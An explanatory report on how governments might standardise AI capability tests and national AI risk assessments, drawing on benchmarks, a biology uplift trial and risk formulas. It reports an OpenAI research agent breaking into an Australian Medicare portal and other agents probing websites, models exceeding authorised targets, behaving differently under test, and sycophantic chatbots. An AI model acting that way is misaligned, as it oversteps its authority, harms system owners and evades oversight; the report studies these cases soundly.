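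Published comparisons don't always make the test conditions clear. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", against 0% for Astra. The sentence does not specify whether Astra's safeguards were on. If they were, they could account for some or all of the improvement.

### Full marks and partial credit

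A model that meets nine of ten requirements on each of 100 legal tasks would score 90% with partial credit and 0% if only perfect work counts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes benchmarks of both kinds in one product launch. OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. On a legal benchmark in the same announcement, one material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score for that piece of work to zero.

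The Agents' Last Exam comparison also covered 122 tasks for OpenAI's model but 113 for Fable, because the leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's tasks that used a fallback model. If Fable had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its score across all 122 would have been 46.3% with zeros on the other nine and 53.7% with full marks on them. That range is wider than OpenAI's claimed lead.

When a model attempts each question several times, testers must also choose how to score the attempts. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. Its average score per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The all-five figure matters to a bank that wants a reliable assistant, but a government assessing misuse should ask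 how often at least one attempt succeeds.

### Faulty questions

Flaws in a test can also raise or lower scores. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, with automatic checks on the model's code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had checks that reject correct solutions, so a model that solved all 500 problems correctly might have scored only 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

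FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in the hardest tier instead of 50. Astra scored 98% on the corrected tier, while the best model at the tier's launch in July 2025 scored about 5% on the original. The corrections can't explain most of that rise, but a careful comparison would require rescoring the earlier model on the 43 problems.

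### What governments could simply agree

Several of these choices resemble the choice of GWP-100, which governments settled by agreement although no measurement could show that 100 years was the right period. Governments could also agree on the success level, the scoring of detected cheats, the harness, the number of attempts, the time limit, the credit rule and the state of the safeguards.

Countries lose little information by agreeing on a single GWP-100 value, because they also report methane in tonnes. The equivalent for AI tests would be to publish the result of every attempt and mark those suspected of cheating. A government that preferred a different rule for scoring the marked attempts could then apply it to the same records. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, and it reported all three figures for Sol.

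The time a person needs for a task, by contrast, has a true value, or at least a true average, but testers often don't know it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. METR's later analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The people it hires are also unusual, since most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample exceedingly small and biased.

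Governments could adopt METR's figures for how long tasks take people as default values, and every country would then calculate the same time horizon from the same test records. But if a task listed at 16 hours really takes 6, every country's result would contain the same error, as happened when dry countries used the IPCC's 1% factor for nitrous oxide.

The trend in METR's time horizons is better known than their level, as is often the case in inventories. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individuals differ from each other. They also rose by 28–47% when the analysis took account of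 people who had tried a task and failed. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out.

A model's maximum ability is also unknown. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and more testing effort can only raise that lower bound. Two governments that agree to stop after 12 attempts will get comparable results, but 12 failures would not prove that the model is incapable. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

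How well a test predicts real work is the hardest thing to establish. OpenAI measures how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But success varied by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing certain kinds of code.

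Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with several hours on METR's scale. The gaps are 41-fold and 33-fold, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR measures tasks by the time outsiders take, which may be up to ten hours for work that an engineer who knows the code does in one. Governments could settle that part by agreeing on whose time to count. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a gap of three to four times, which only more data from real workplaces could explain.

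METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in an update on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A method that covered such work would be more realistic, but it would probably give less consistent results between countries because scoring the work takes human judgement.

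### Tests that last a few months

A common objection to a reference method is that AI tests go out of date before governments can agree on them. Recent dates support it:

| Test | First available | When models reached its limit |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | July 2025 | September 2026, at 98% |
| METR's enlarged task set | January 2026 | "Nearly saturated" by February; unreliable above 16 hours, METR warned in May |
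| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, at 99.9% with OpenAI's harness |
| Zero Energy | Late 2026 | Solved the first time AISI used it |

METR made the February judgement on its tasks in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), only weeks after the enlarged set appeared. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier in the year, failed every attempt, but both newer OpenAI models succeeded. After the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

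With the Standard harness, the best ARC-AGI-3 score in September was still below two-thirds of the maximum, so the choice of harness can even affect when a test becomes too easy to be useful. The other tests in the table became too easy because models improved. Governments could keep the procedure and replace the tasks, but replacing them is slow and expensive.

Recent estimates have the horizon doubling about every four months, compared with about seven months in METR's original chart of March 2025. If the faster pace continues while a team spends five months building a test and then uses it for a year, the horizon would grow about 19-fold over those 17 months. If the best model starts at 12 hours, the test needs tasks of around 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks. Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take about ten years of paid work, so the team would probably estimate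 most of the times instead, and would rely on such estimates more the faster AI improves.

Scores on a new set of tasks also have to be linked to scores on the old one, or the trend will break. Inventory compilers handle a change of method by using both methods for a few years, and METR did something similar in January when it scored Claude Opus 4.5 on both its old and its enlarged sets. The upper end of the model's range was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old set and 2.3 times on the enlarged set. The link works only while the model still fails some of the old tasks. Once a model solves nearly all of them, the old set can show only that its ability is above what the set can measure, so the new tasks have to be ready before then.

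## From test results to a national AI risk assessment: a design and its disputes

The method below is an invented example of how assessors might use test scores, which describe an AI model, to produce a risk assessment that describes a country. Its arithmetic is simplified from what Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) proposed for the research organisation SaferAI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

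### A method in three steps

In step 1, governments agree on a list of risks and a unit of harm for each, such as deaths or money lost. The list might include attacks on computer networks, help with biological weapons, fraud, and wrong decisions by public services. Every country reports on every item or enters a code that explains the gap, as inventory compilers do.

In step 2, each country gathers evidence of how much AI adds to each risk, at one of three tiers modelled on those of the IPCC guidelines:

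| Tier | Evidence | What the country needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test results that an international body publishes as default values | Someone to look them up |
| 2 | The country's own tests of models that people there can get | Testers, computing time, tests in local languages |
| 3 | Tests at the developer with full access, including unreleased models and models without safeguards | The developer's consent, or a law that compels it |

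An example from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows why Tier 2 matters. An AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, and a test written for English-speaking bank customers would miss it.

Step 3 is a multiplication:

expected yearly harm = baseline harm × uplift × exposure

The baseline is the harm that a reference country would expect in a year if nobody used AI. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies that harm. Exposure is how much harm a country would suffer relative to the reference country, given its size and defences, so a country with an exposure of 0.5 would suffer half as much.

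Murray and colleagues split the baseline more finely, into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 50 criminal groups each try four times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause 10 million dollars of damage per success, the baseline is 100 million dollars a year. An AI model that raised each of the four numbers by 10% would raise the total by 46%, because the numbers are multiplied together.

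The uplift also depends on how many attackers use AI. If a model makes its users 1.4 times as harmful but only a quarter of attackers use it, the uplift for the country is 1 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 1.1.

### What the laboratory trial measured

Uplift is the hardest of the three numbers to measure, because someone has to compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to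 make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main result was null. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

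Other results favoured the AI group. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% chance that the true factor is above 1. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so its estimate deserves less confidence than a registered result with the same range.

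Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available to them only on day 28. Companies had released better models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. The participants were also novices at using AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

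### From 100 to 140

Suppose an international body nevertheless adopted 1.4 as the Tier 1 default for uplift. A country with a baseline harm of 100 (an invented figure) and an exposure of 1 would report an expected harm of 140, with a range of 74 to 262. It could not rule out that AI reduces the harm, has no effect on it or more than doubles it.

The body would first have to choose which of the trial's figures to use:

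| Figure from the trial | Uplift | Harm on a baseline of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed all three core tasks, as counted | 0.8 | 80 (24 to 262) |
| The same three tasks, according to the statistical model | 1.3 | 130 (69 to 235) |
| A typical laboratory task, according to the statistical model | 1.4 | 140 (74 to 262) |

A government could use the same trial of 153 people to report that AI lowers the risk by a fifth, if it preferred the registered result, or raises it by two-fifths, if it preferred the model. The trial also left out finding the materials and setting up a laboratory, and it measured laboratory success rather than harm, so none of the three figures is the uplift that the formula needs.

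The baseline and exposure are uncertain as well. With errors this large, assessors would express each one as a factor, such as "within three times either way", and combine the factors through their logarithms:

ln(combined factor) = √((ln a)² + (ln b)² + (ln c)²)

The trial result is uncertain by a factor of roughly 1.9. If the baseline is uncertain by a factor of 3 and exposure by a factor of 2, the combined factor is about 4.3, which gives the estimate of 140 a range of 33 to 600. A perfect uplift trial would narrow that range only to 38–510, because most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, as it did from the emission factor in the cattle estimate.

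A change over time is easier to estimate. If a new trial found an uplift of 2.8, the expected harm would double whatever the baseline, provided the baseline and exposure stayed the same. But a country that kept using the 2025 default would report a flat trend while the models improved, just as a default emission factor does not reflect a rise in milk yields. An uplift default would therefore need a date and probably an expiry date, after which countries could cite it only with a warning.

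### Which risks belong on the list

Murray and colleagues designed their method for the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the job market.

There is a good argument for limiting the list to those four. A pathogen or computer worm made with AI in one country can spread to all the others, so each government has a direct interest in its neighbours' assessments. A common method would add most where records are missing, whereas fraud and discrimination already appear in court records, surveys and police statistics. A ministry with three officials is also more likely to complete a short list.

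The opposing argument starts from harm that is already happening. According to the Panel, AI-faked sexual images and AI-generated child abuse material are circulating more often, and researchers have linked several deaths to chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes. Many of these harms fall on already disadvantaged people. Assessors can check estimates of present harm against actual cases and improve them, which they can't do for a catastrophe that may never happen. A government whose citizens lose money to AI scams every day has little reason to assign its few experts to an assessment that leaves scams out.

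Exclusion from AI's benefits is harder to assess this way. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test AI for a small fraction of them. Someone whose language is missing loses a benefit, but no attacker or single event causes the loss, so the assessment has no attacks or events to count and multiply. Default values would also transfer poorly between countries. The Panel reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

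Multiplying likelihood by harm also makes very different risks look alike. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths gives 100 expected deaths a year, the same as a fault in hospital software that kills 100 people every year. The first estimate might be wrong by a factor of 100 and the second by 10 percent. A reasonable list would put sudden events and harms that build up slowly in separate tables, using the calculation for the first and plain indicators for the second, with no combined total. Ministers might then focus on whichever table had the more dramatic numbers.

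### Which country reports an agent's break-in

An incident in Australia shows how hard it can be to assign a risk to a country. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It also read parts of the site's internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

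OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian agency on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for security tips, and staff there first read the message the next day. Nobody in Australia had noticed the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

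The United States should report the incident, by analogy with the fuel-sales rule in emission inventories, because the American developer had the only records. A developer's home government can also inspect the company and order it to change its training, which Australia could not do. However, this rule relies on the government that has the most to report and perhaps least wants to report it. The United States, which voted against the UN Panel, might leave its column blank.

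If Australia reports instead, the duty falls on the country that has a reason to get the number right and knows its own weak points. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026), officials described the portal as an old system and have since switched it off. But for 83 days after the break-in, Australia would have reported nothing and believed that was correct.

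Countries can divide the work because, in the formula, uplift depends on the model and exposure depends on the country. The affected country would report the harm, and the country with power over the developer would supply the test results and the record of incidents. A world total would add up only the harm, so it would not count the break-in twice.

Reporting gets more complicated when three countries are involved. Suppose a firm trains a model in country X, a company in Y buys it, and a customer in Z uses it to defraud people there. Z would report the fraud, but X may no longer have any power over the model and Y may never have tested it. Y should probably have the duty to supply evidence, because the present owner is there. If the firm in X had instead published the model for anyone to download, no company could monitor its use, so Z would have no usage data, though its own testers could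 examine the model as closely as they liked.

Australia plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would set up a regulator and require companies to report break-ins by their AI agents, instead of relying on foreign companies' goodwill. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told its parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies would also have to open their models for evaluation, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. In the illustration's terms, the law would move Australia from Tier 2 to Tier 3. If a country with a much smaller market passed a similar law, a developer might stop selling there.

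### Estimating what has never happened

Many risks on the list have no record from which to calculate a baseline, and years without an attack are only weak evidence that the baseline is low. Assessors therefore have to rely on judgement, usually that of experts.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this for cyber attacks, where there is at least some history. They built models of nine kinds of attack and asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change one of them. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They agreed fairly well on probabilities, which can only lie between 0 and 1, but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Their estimates varied more as the AI test they had to interpret got harder, so the estimates were least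 reliable for the most capable systems. In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time raised the total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Forecasts of rarer events differ even more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them specialists and half superforecasters, people who have done well at predicting near-term events. The two groups disagreed substantially about how likely an engineered pathogen is to kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The paper still treats their answers as probably the best estimates available, but stresses that they may be wrong.

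The laboratory trial is one of the few cases where experts predicted a result that someone then measured. Specialists and superforecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Their forecasts were about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group. The experts clearly underestimated how hard the work is. They may also have been wrong about how much AI helps, but the ratio between their two forecasts, 2.25, lies within the trial's range for uplift.

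Proponents argue for using such numbers anyway because verbal estimates are worse. Murray and colleagues point out in their paper on method that a prediction of a "significant" increase is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of a tenfold rise in damages is clearly wrong if damages stay level. Experts who publish numbers can also find out which step of the attack they disagree about. Aviation regulators have long used numbers, and American rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

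Aviation, though, has data from millions of flights a year, and engineers can test parts until they break. With AI risks, a precise figure could give a guess more authority than it deserves, and a minister may notice the estimate of 140 but overlook the range of 33 to 600. A compromise is to report only rough bands. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and others that sorts likelihoods into bands, each covering an order of magnitude. The illustration's range would span two bands, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. Governments could also ask the same experts to forecast things that will be measured within a year, such as the results of the next uplift trial, and publish how accurate each expert's forecasts are.

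Countries without experts might ask an AI model to estimate the risks instead. Murray and colleagues tested this in their cyber study, partly because human panels are slow and expensive. The AI estimates closely matched the human ones on probabilities, but they usually predicted less uplift and a lower total risk, and the gap was wider for more capable systems. They also expressed less uncertainty. A country that used AI to estimate the risks of AI could therefore expect a lower figure with a narrower range than a human panel would give.

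### Who writes the defaults

The Panel counts 107 notable AI models released in 2025. American institutions produced 59 of them, Chinese institutions 35, and other countries 13. 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major international discussions on AI governance. If the states that build AI wrote the default values, most of the world would assess AI risk with numbers from governments whose companies sell AI.

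India had reason to object when the United States estimated Indian rice emissions from fields elsewhere, and using the uplift trial's result as a default for other countries would raise a similar problem. The participants lived around Boston, spoke English, and worked in a fully equipped laboratory with access to the whole internet. Where there are few good videos and textbooks in the local language, AI might help people much more than it did in Boston, because they have less else to learn from. It might also help less, because the models are worse in that language too, and nobody has measured which is the case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues disclosed this and say that the funders had no authority over the design, but a government that distrusts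 the industry would probably want a second trial before accepting the result.

On the other side, without foreign defaults the poorest countries would have no estimate at all, and the Panel considers these countries the most vulnerable to misuse of AI. The states that build AI have the models, testers and records needed to write defaults, and anyone with a better measurement can correct those defaults, as India's scientists showed.

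The weak point in this defence is the cost of replacing a default. India needed several institutes and universities to replace one number. A country that can't afford Tier 2 tests can't reject a default in practice, even though the rules allow it. It would help to require the body that publishes the defaults to include researchers from countries that don't build AI and to pay for at least some trials there.

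The body would also have to decide how cautious a default should be. The middle of the trial's range gives 140, and the upper end gives 262. If poor countries had to use the upper end while rich ones reported 140 from their own tests, the poor ones would look almost twice as dangerous because they had not tested. Banks might then treat them as riskier, as they do countries with bad ratings for money laundering. Making the middle figure the default for everyone avoids this, but gives countries less reason to pay for tests that might produce a higher result.

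### Whether a threshold is a hidden target

The Paris inventory rules cover only measurement, but many proposals for AI go further. Murray and colleagues expect their estimates to help regulators and companies set thresholds of expected harm above which a model shouldn't go on sale.

If governments agreed to call any risk above 200 "high", the country in the illustration, at 140, would pass. But it would fail if the rule applied to the top of its range, 262. The choice of figure would affect the result as much as the threshold itself, even though it looks like a technical detail. A country at 190 could also exceed the threshold because testers changed the time limit on a test, without any change in its actual risk.

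Governments that want to set their own policy have good reason to be suspicious of a common threshold for AI, which could constrain them indirectly, as the voluntary Codex standards do. A government that accepted a "high" risk, perhaps because it expects large benefits from AI in its hospitals, would have to justify this to foreign investors and its own courts, although it had agreed only to measure the risk.

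Without any threshold, however, an assessment may lead to no action, and developers would continue to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Supporters of a common threshold can argue that it would take this decision away from companies rather than governments. They can also argue that a country allowed to set its own threshold after seeing its result will tend to set it just above that result.

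Both sides might accept a threshold that triggers only more measurement, as the key category rule does in inventories. If the top of a risk's range exceeded 200, the country could be required to move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and developers could be required to admit its testers. A government could still ignore the result, but it would be harder to stop others, such as insurers or trade negotiators, from using the threshold for their own purposes.

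### Counting only what can be counted

Many of these disputes would disappear if countries reported only computing power, AI models and incidents, which they can count. They would not need to consult experts or use a default uplift or a threshold. Some of the figures already exist. The Panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both keep databases of AI incidents, and providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents that occur in the EU.

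Such counts resemble the activity data in an inventory, and a country could start collecting them next year. Inspectors can check a data centre against its electricity bill. But AI has no equivalent of emission factors to convert the counts into an estimate of harm. A country that hosts a huge data centre for foreign customers may face little risk from it, and a country with no data centres can lose millions to fraudsters using models run abroad. If governments mistook the counts for a measure of risk, they would focus on the countries that build AI and largely overlook those it harms.

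Incidents are more closely related to harm than test results are, but they are harder to count. Besides the Medicare case, the research group Transluce found three episodes in May and June in which agents looked for weaknesses in websites, according to Diario TI. The sites belonged to an Australian health agency, an American data service and a university library in New Mexico. Transluce saw no evidence of a successful break-in at any of them, and linked only the episodes at the health agency and the data service directly to a group of agents that it attributes to OpenAI. Counting only confirmed break-ins gives one incident, while including attempts gives four, or three by OpenAI's agents. The Australian agency may be the one that the Medicare agent had tried first, in which case one agent's work on one task could count as one incident or two. Reports also differ on the date, because it was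 still 18 June in America.

The number of reports also depends on whether reporting is mandatory. When Australia's law takes effect, the country's count will probably jump, as the number of suspicious transaction reports does when banks become more diligent, and Australia will look more dangerous than neighbours that don't require reports. Inventory compilers would respond to such a change by recalculating the earlier years, and this is at least partly possible for AI agents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in almost two months later by searching its old logs. If developers had to keep such logs for some years and search them again whenever the definition of an incident changed, governments could revise the earlier counts to match.
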